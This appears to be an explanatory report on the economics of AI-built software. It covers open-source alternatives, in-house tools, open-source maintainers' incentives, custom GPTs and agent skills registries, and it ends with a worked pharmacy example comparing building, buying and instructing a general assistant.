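An organisation can have an agent adapt open-source software, whose code anyone may use and change, instead of writing a tool from scratch. Malo and colleagues counted GitHub projects whose developers call them an "open source alternative", and found that they rose from 3.3 per 100,000 new projects in 2022 to 11.9 in the year to October 2026. Among projects that at least ten people had bookmarked, the rate rose from 91 to 290.

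They also searched for free alternatives to 12 commercial products chosen in advance and found 575. Some of the matches rely on keywords, so the true number is lower. Two-thirds of the projects were older than February 2025, which the researchers treat as the arrival of coding agents. The newer ones tend to target narrow products. All six alternatives to Screen Studio, a screen recorder, appeared after that date, as did four of the five alternatives to Smallpdf, which edits PDF files. The search found no new alternatives to QuillBot, a paraphrasing tool, perhaps because a general assistant can paraphrase without a separate tool.

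Brandon Thomas, a software engineer annoyed by Adobe's subscription prices and cancellation fees, led the development of Craft, a suite of free programs modelled on products such as Photoshop, Premiere Pro, Excel and AutoCAD. The project published 12 applications between 30 September and 7 October 2026. After 12 days of public work it had 2.6 million lines of code and 11,760 commits. At least 61% of the commits credited an AI tool, most often Claude Opus 5.5. Several applications had been started earlier, so the work took somewhat longer than 12 days. Thomas also had help from 876 outsiders who submitted changes and 2,075 who reported problems or made requests.

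The makers describe the programs as unfinished. The median rating in their plans is 50% ready for real work, ranging from 38% for the AutoCAD equivalent to 62% for the one modelled on Illustrator. In early October, the project's own page, ArtCraft's *Crafting Apps*, listed seven of the programs, each marked "early alpha" or "in development".

Reviewers broadly agreed that the suite could not yet replace Adobe's for most professional users. Creative Bloq's *I tried those free AI-coded Adobe Creative Cloud clones* concluded that it was not ready to replace Photoshop or Premiere. Popular AI's *ArtCraft review* (2026) found that the Photoshop equivalent could do real image editing and that the Illustrator equivalent could handle ordinary jobs. But performance was uneven, professional features were missing, and exchanging files with other programs was unreliable.

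A half-finished replacement may be enough for someone who only needs to crop photographs or combine PDFs. Malo and colleagues suggest that an organisation could take the part it needs and ignore the rest. It is unknown whether many will. The suite's files had 4.1 million downloads, but that figure includes automatic updates, and people may download the files without cancelling a subscription.

New alternatives may also lack maintainers. In a smaller sample, the median alternative that predated ChatGPT had 167 contributors, and the median recent one had four. Older projects have had longer to recruit contributors, which must explain part of the difference. Still, a company that relies on a project with four contributors may have to maintain it itself.

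### Purchases, installations and private tools

If organisations were replacing purchased software with their own on a large scale, sales of ready-made software should be weaker. Malo and colleagues looked for this effect in the US national accounts, which divide business investment in software into three kinds.

| Kind of software | Share of investment, 2022 | Share of investment, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
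| Packaged (ready-made) | 46.3% | 49.6% |
| Custom (written to order by another firm) | 39.7% | 37.1% |
| In-house (written by the firm's own staff) | 14.0% | 13.3% |

Packaged software gained share, mostly from custom work, while the in-house share fell slightly. Employment at software publishers was 652,900 in August 2026, less than 2% below its 2022 peak.

Installations show a similar pattern. Mac users, many of them developers, use the free program Homebrew to install other software. Yearly Homebrew installations of Postman, a tool for testing connections between programs, rose from 63,350 in 2019 to 139,258 in 2026. Those of Notion, which organises notes and projects, rose from 6,140 to 60,782, and an open-source rival, AppFlowy, reached only 2.4% of Notion's total. Bruno, a free alternative to Postman, reached 54% of Postman's figure, but its developers started it before ChatGPT was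 released. Installations do not necessarily mean paid subscriptions, since both Postman and Notion have free versions.

A modest shift would not be visible in any of these figures. If a third of organisations each gave up purchases worth 1% of their software budgets, total purchases would fall by about 0.3%, far less than the yearly changes in spending. The investment figures also stop at 2025, the year coding agents came into wide use, while McKinsey ran its survey in mid-2026.

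The accounts are worse at measuring what organisations build. An in-house tool has no market price, so statisticians value it by what the firm pays its developers to make it. In the screen recorder example, writing the program by hand would add $40,000 of developers' time to investment, while writing it with an agent would add only $3,000. A firm could make ten such tools with an agent and still record less investment than for one written by hand. A fall in the in-house share is therefore compatible with a large rise in the number of in-house tools or with no rise at all.

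Tools made by people who are not developers are even harder to measure. The pharmacist's ordering program would probably add nothing to measured investment, because no developer was paid to write it. It would not appear in an app store or on GitHub, and no customer would rate it. Counts of new apps and their users therefore leave out the part of the tail where building is most likely to be worthwhile. Surveys can cover these tools, but they depend on what people remember and choose to report.

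A better test would follow the same organisations over several years. Malo and colleagues propose recording what each tool costs to write, check, host and maintain, whether people keep using it, and what the organisation stops buying. They suggest that comparable surveys should show whether the 18.6% has risen by 2028. If in-house building keeps growing while purchases hold steady, that would weaken the case that in-house tools are replacing bought ones, but the new tools might still serve needs nobody had served before.

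### What building does to shared code

An agent that makes a screen recorder will normally use open-source packages, ready-made code that captures the screen or compresses the video. Without them, the 30 hours in the example would be far too few. Volunteers and small teams maintain many of these packages and benefit indirectly when people use them. A developer who reads a package's documentation may hire its author, buy a paid extra, report a fault or spread the author's reputation. When an agent uses the package, the agent's owner may never learn the package's name.

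*Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) presents an economic model of this problem. Developers pay to create a project, find out how good it is, and share it only if the expected reward from users covers the cost of sharing, which includes documentation and upkeep. The number of shared packages is then proportional to the reward per user divided by the cost of sharing. Users choose a package and then use it directly or through an AI tool. Developers also use packages to write new ones, so a richer supply makes new packages cheaper to create.

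AI has two effects in the model. It makes each package easier to use, and it reduces the number of people who use packages directly, which reduces the maintainers' reward. Users gain from better packages, easier use and a wider choice:

> value to users = average quality × ease of use × (number of packages)^(1/σ)

Here σ measures how readily users switch from one package to another, as in the demand models for songs and apps, though on a different scale. The economists set it at about 1.5. Suppose that 70% of use goes through AI and that maintainers earn only from the other 30%. The number of shared packages then falls by 70%, which cuts the last term to 0.45 of its old value. AI makes each package 1.49 times as useful, and average quality falls to 0.95 of its old level. Multiplying the three gives 0.64, so users get about 36% less value than before.

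The result reverses if only developers use AI and final users still deal with packages directly. The table gives both cases, calculated from the paper's formulas with its preferred values.

| With 70% of use through AI | Projects started | Packages shared | Average quality | Value to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only developers use AI, and the reward per user stays the same | +16% | no change | +5% | +5% |
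| Final users also use AI, and the reward falls with direct use | −74% | −70% | −5% | −36% |

The gloomy case holds only if maintainers' income depends entirely on direct use. There is some evidence that the two are linked. The creator of Tailwind, a popular package for designing web pages, reported that visits to its documentation had fallen about 40% since early 2023 and that revenue was down nearly 80%, although more people than ever were using it. But Tailwind sells ready-made page designs, which AI tools can now produce, so it may have lost sales for that reason too. Monthly questions on Stack Overflow fell from about 113,000 in 2022 to 986 in September 2026, but they had already fallen by more than a third between 2017 and 2022.

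Open source also receives substantial support that does not depend on how people use a package. A 2024 survey cited in the paper estimated that organisations contribute $7.7 billion a year, mostly as their employees' working time. Koren and colleagues calculate that this kind of support would have to provide at least 84% of maintainers' income for as many projects to start as before. The share is so high because AI cuts development costs by only about 12% in their example, which offsets a loss of only about 11% of maintainers' reward per user. They judge that existing support falls well short of 84% for many projects.

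Whether users lose at all also depends on the model's assumption that direct and AI-assisted use of one package are closer substitutes than two different packages. This is plausible, but if the two kinds of substitution were equally easy, the gain from easier use would exactly offset the loss of variety. Nobody has measured σ for open-source packages, and the economists took their value from a study of video games.

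Neither case of the model predicts that developers will share more packages, yet growth in new packages jumped after February 2025, from 19% a year to 123% for the programming language Rust and from 1% to 23% for Python, according to Malo and colleagues. One likely reason for the mismatch is that the model holds the cost of sharing constant, while agents also write documentation and prepare packages for release. If the cost of sharing fell by 70% along with the reward, the number of shared packages would not change. Spam and abandoned experiments may also explain some of the growth, and the loss of maintainers could take years to show.

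Koren and colleagues propose that AI companies share subscription revenue with maintainers according to use, as music services do with musicians. Use would be easy to measure because coding agents load the packages themselves. The money would go to packages that many people depend on. As in music, most contributors would receive nothing, since only about 10 million of GitHub's 125 million projects have ever been bookmarked.

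An organisation that builds its own tools has a direct interest in whether the packages they depend on survive. In the screen recorder example, building was only $2,000 cheaper than buying over three years. If the volunteers who maintain the video package stopped and the department had to spend one more hour a month fixing it, the subscription would be cheaper.

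## Specialised assistants inside general AI products

A pharmacist who wants help with letters to insurers may not need a separate program. If the pharmacy already pays for a general AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude, the pharmacist can write a page on how the letters should read, attach the insurers' rules and a few good examples, and have the assistant draft them. At $40 an hour, three hours of setup costs $120, a fifth of what the pharmacist's ordering program cost to build.

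### Rare cases before and after general models

Six years ago, a specialised assistant was an expensive product. In *Taming the Tail*, written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Casado and Bornstein (2020) argued that AI companies often had lower profit margins than other software firms because of a long tail of rare inputs, such as unusual questions to a chatbot. This is different from a long tail of products.

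At the time, developers usually trained a model on labelled examples of one task. The model did well on common inputs and badly on rare ones, which together often made up most of the inputs, so developers kept collecting data and retraining. Eventually they might need ten times as much data to make the product seem twice as good. Casado and Bornstein had heard that AI applications could cost three to five times as much to develop as ordinary software. Differences between customers added more work. Companies that analysed factory floors, for example, often ended up with a separate model for each customer or assembly line.

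Few niche markets could support such costs. If the invented firm's program had cost four times as much to build, $160,000 instead of $40,000, the firm would have needed 311 customers, even without counting the cost of extra work for each one. Its trade has only 200 potential customers.

Casado and Bornstein thought that large pre-trained models such as GPT-3 might reduce the work of handling rare cases, but few companies were using them heavily in 2020. General models have since improved enough that people can adapt them with written instructions instead of training. The model's developer now pays to cover most of the rare cases and spreads that cost over all users.

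### The GPT Store

OpenAI began letting users make their own versions of ChatGPT, called GPTs, in November 2023. It opened a store for them in January 2024, after postponing the launch twice, according to Coinspeaker's *OpenAI Launches GPT Store for Custom Chatbots*. Users can make a GPT without writing code. A GPT can contain instructions, reference files, a choice of tools such as web search, and connections to outside services, according to OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT*.

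The supply of custom GPTs grew very quickly at first. *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (2025) examined a 5% sample of a large collection of GPTs. The sample contained nearly 9,000 GPTs after one month and about 12,500 after two, which implies about 250,000 in the full collection. Growth slowed after 19 January 2024, within days of the GPT Store's opening. The paper suggests that this happened because the market was saturated and makers had few ways to earn money.

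By the time the store opened, users had made millions of GPTs, far more than the collection held. Many makers must have kept theirs private, and others were hard to find. *GPTs Window Shopping* (2024) reports that the store had no complete index and that keyword searches showed only 12 more results at a time.

*A First Look at GPT Apps* (2024) found that more than 80% of public GPTs had fewer than 100 conversations in each of the two stores it examined. That would be disappointing for someone hoping to sell subscriptions, but it could be a success for a GPT that a department of twelve people made for itself. *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (2024) found that the least used GPTs also seemed to go longer without updates. The lack of updates may have driven users away, or makers may have stopped updating GPTs that few people used. Makers also had little to learn from, because OpenAI does not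 let them read users' conversations.

OpenAI is retiring custom GPTs on all its plans. People with personal accounts can no longer create them, and existing ones will stop working for most Enterprise customers on 11 December 2026. Their replacements are plugins, which combine instructions, reference files and connected apps. OpenAI plans to help makers move, but its *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ* warns that people who can use a public GPT may not have access to the plugin that replaces it. A maker with a few hundred regular users would have to win them over again. A program that runs on a firm's own website avoids this risk, though the firm has to pay for hosting.

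### Skills and connectors

Anthropic introduced agent skills in October 2025. A skill is a folder containing a text file of instructions, sometimes with scripts and reference documents. The agent starts with only the name and a short description of each skill. When a task seems to match a description, it loads the full instructions and follows them. The median skill in one large registry was 1,414 tokens long, or about a thousand words.

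A connector links an agent to a separate program, such as a pharmacy's stock database. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in 2024. *Harness Engineering* (2026) studied the source code of 11 coding agents and found that nine supported skills and eight supported MCP. Skills are cheaper to supply because a connector needs a program that someone keeps running.

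Several research groups have counted skills. *GitSkills* (Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues, 2026) searched public GitHub projects. *Agent Skills* (Ling, Zhong and Huang, 2026) and *SkVM* (2026) examined skills.sh, a public registry. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) studied ClawHub, the registry for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became very popular in early 2026.

| Study | Collection | Skills | Copies or use |
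|---|---|---|---|
| Destefanis and colleagues | Public GitHub, July 2026 | 3.8 million | 50.5% are exact copies of another file |
| Ling and colleagues | skills.sh, February 2026 | 40,285 | 46.3% share a name with another skill |
| *SkVM* | skills.sh, later snapshot | 89,280 | 89% have fewer than 86 downloads |
| Xiong and Zhang | ClawHub, June 2026 | 65,175 | Median of 515 downloads; the top 10% have 46.9% of the total |

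GitHub held about 1.9 million skill files nine months after the format appeared, not counting copies or files in private projects.

Downloads on ClawHub were much more evenly spread than in mobile app stores. The top 1% of skills had 21% of downloads, and the less popular half had 19%. Automated programs may account for part of this evenness. If they download everything in the registry, they add about the same number to every skill, which makes the unpopular ones look more used than they are. Nearly 78% of the skills had neither a star nor a comment.

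It is hard to tell how many skills their makers have abandoned. New listings on ClawHub peaked in March 2026 and had fallen steeply by May. About 59% of the skills listed in June had only ever had one version, and nearly all were still listed three weeks later. But listings are free to leave up, and a page of good instructions may not need a second version. Neglected skills can do harm when they go out of date. Gao, Baltes and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Registry to Repository* that a person who reads outdated instructions can notice the problem and work around it, whereas an agent may carry them out.

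The skills people publish differ from the ones they install. Ling and colleagues found that software engineering accounted for 55% of the skills on skills.sh, while web search accounted for 1.4% of the skills but about 12% of installations. Both categories serve general needs, and most publishers are programmers, so public registries contain little evidence about trades such as pharmacy or driving instruction.

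Makers earn nothing directly from skills.sh, where every skill is open source. Companies can still benefit if they have something else to sell, which independent makers do not. *@skills* (2026) counted 138 official skills from Amazon Web Services and 92 from Google, and Stripe publishes skills for its payment service. A skill that helps an agent use Stripe can bring Stripe more payments to process, so Stripe doesn't need to charge for it.

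### When the general assistant does the job

Cheap customisation leads to a prediction that competes with the long-tail theory. If the general assistant can do a niche task itself, people in the niche get what they need, but no niche product or niche firm appears. Someone who already has an assistant will pay a specialist only for the difference:

> highest price a buyer will pay = value of the specialist's program − value of the assistant with the buyer's own instructions

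Suppose the invented firm's program saves each pharmacy two hours a week, worth $4,000 a year. If the assistant saves 1.8 hours, worth $3,600, a pharmacy will pay at most $400 a year for the program, less than the $600 the firm charges. Even if the program cost nothing to build, the firm would need 400 customers at that price to break even, and the trade has only 200. With all 200 as customers, it would have to charge at least $500. The firm therefore can't break even once the assistant does more than seven-eighths of the job, although its program is still better.

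In *Beyond Gain*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested how often a model can already do what a skill teaches. They drew skills at random from a public collection and had another model write a task for each. They ran Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open model, on each task with and without the skill. They counted a skill as unnecessary if the model, without it, scored at least 0.8 out of 1 on the points that tested the skill's content. A high score could also mean that the task was too easy, so they kept only tasks on which at least one other model did better with the skill.

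The model did not need 26% of the 844 skills that passed this check. In a second public library, the figure was 14%. The 26% figure may be too low for public skills in general, because the researchers had replaced or dropped tasks that were easy for the model at the start. The results also varied between models, so a skill that is useless for one can still help another.

Wang and colleagues also cite an evaluation of 49 public skills for software engineering, in which 39 did not raise the agent's success rate. With 24 of these, the agent passed every task whether or not it had the skill, and with the other 15 it failed some tasks either way.

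*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and agent software on 87 tasks, most of which would take a specialist more than an hour. Carefully chosen skills written by people raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. The gain was largest in natural science, from 42.0% to 70.8%, and smallest in mathematics, from 45.7% to 55.4%. Li and his co-authors think the gain varies with how well a model's training covers each field. The average gain is probably higher than a typical skill would bring, because they rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference.

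In a further test, agents wrote their own skills before attempting the tasks. They did 8 to 12 percentage points worse than with no skills on all three combinations tested. This was partly because writing the skills took time and agents failed to use what they had written, but some of the skills also contained errors stated with confidence. The useful knowledge in the skills tested earlier had come from people who knew the work.

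The knowledge in skills may gradually become less valuable as models improve. In the same agent software, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 42.1% of the tasks without skills and 53.1% with them. The newer Opus 4.8 passed 45.7% and 54.1%, a gain of 8.4 points instead of 11.1. One pair of models is weak evidence, and GPT-5.5, which had the highest pass rate without skills, still gained 15.8 points in that software.

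Recent growth in app revenue came mainly from generative AI apps. This is consistent with absorption but does not prove it, because people can pay for an assistant and keep their other subscriptions. Narrow writing tools should be among the first products to lose customers, since every general assistant can draft and rephrase text. By February 2026, people had installed the 2,212 text-generation skills on skills.sh about 390,000 times, so many were getting free writing help inside a general agent. This and the lack of new free rivals to QuillBot fit the prediction, but they do not show how many customers the paid tools have lost.

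### What a specialist can still sell

A specialist can charge for taking responsibility for mistakes, but this protects it against competition from a general assistant only if it makes fewer of them. Suppose the assistant's letters carry a 2% chance each year of a mistake that costs the pharmacy $20,000, an expected loss of $400. A specialist that covered this loss by contract could charge up to $800, with $400 for the extra time saved and $400 for the protection. If careful testing cut the chance of a mistake to 0.5%, claims would cost the firm $100 per customer a year, and it would need 133 customers to recover a build cost of $40,000. If its letters were no more reliable than the assistant's, claims would cost $400 per customer and it would need 533.

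Trust matters for a similar reason. Xiong and Zhang found text relating to sensitive abilities, such as running commands or using the network, in 85% of the ClawHub skills they could read. Many skills need these abilities to work, so this does not make them dangerous, but the registry's automated scanners were poor at identifying the skills that needed a closer look. Two reviewers experienced in software security examined 180 skills drawn from a pool of 276, and the best of three scanners caught only 61% of those the reviewers thought needed one. After weighting to the full pool, about 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged also needed a closer look. The pool does not represent the whole registry. Still, a pharmacy with patients' records has reason to prefer a vendor it knows to an anonymous download, although a pharmacist who writes the instructions personally also avoids the problem.

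Private data can also keep a specialist in business. Casado and Bornstein observed that commercial or regulatory rules often keep customers' data apart, which in 2020 made it harder to train one model for everyone. The same separation now limits what a general model can learn. For example, a wholesaler with the only up-to-date list of drug shortages has information that no assistant can infer. It could charge for a connector that lets pharmacists query the list through the assistant, without selling a whole program.

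Connections to other systems take continuing work. Ling and colleagues suggest that good search and database skills are scarce because their makers have to design queries carefully and keep up with changes in outside services. The invented firm's $40,000 a year of maintenance includes the same kind of upkeep, which a better model does not remove as long as insurers keep changing their systems.

A specialist could give up its own program and sell only this upkeep. Suppose the firm spent $5,000 building a connector and $10,000 a year maintaining it. It charged each customer $200 a year, and spent $150 winning each one and $50 a year serving them. Over three years, each customer would contribute $300 towards the connector's $35,000 cost, so the firm would need 117 of the 200 pharmacies to break even. It would also depend on the owner of the assistant, as the makers of custom GPTs did.

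### Many uses, few sellers

The long tail can refer to the many uncommon jobs people get done, each of which matters to only a few of them, or to the many small businesses that earn money from those jobs. The two largely coincided for books and music, because each obscure title had an author or a label behind it, however little they earned. Assistants specialised by written instructions can have a long tail of uses without a long tail of sellers, because users can write the instructions themselves.

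Gao and colleagues compared the skills published on skills.sh with 23,199 skills from 5,876 software projects on GitHub. They excluded projects with fewer than ten stars and collections of skills, so most of those left were working projects. They matched skills by name and then by text, and traced 16% of the project skills to skills.sh. Another 76% had no match there, and the remaining 8% lacked the label needed for matching. Some of the 76% may have been copied from elsewhere, but many are probably instructions that a team wrote for its own code.

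Projects that used a published skill mostly took it as it was. About 70% of the matched pairs were almost identical, and developers never changed 53% of the reused skills after adopting them. *Skill Constellations* (2026) similarly found that most projects on GitHub share no skill with any other, and that almost all copying comes from a few projects. People usually copy whole catalogues rather than single skills. Public skills therefore have a small head of widely copied collections, while private skills form a very long tail that nobody sells.

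These studies cover programmers, who keep their instructions in files that researchers can search. The pharmacist's page about insurers' letters would stay in a private account and go uncounted, like the private tools people build with coding agents.

The trade as a whole could still do well without a software firm. If each pharmacist spends $120 worth of time writing instructions for the assistant, which the pharmacy already pays for, and it saves 1.8 hours a week, each pharmacy gains $3,480 in the first year. The trade gains $696,000, slightly more than the $680,000 it would gain from the specialist's $600 program.
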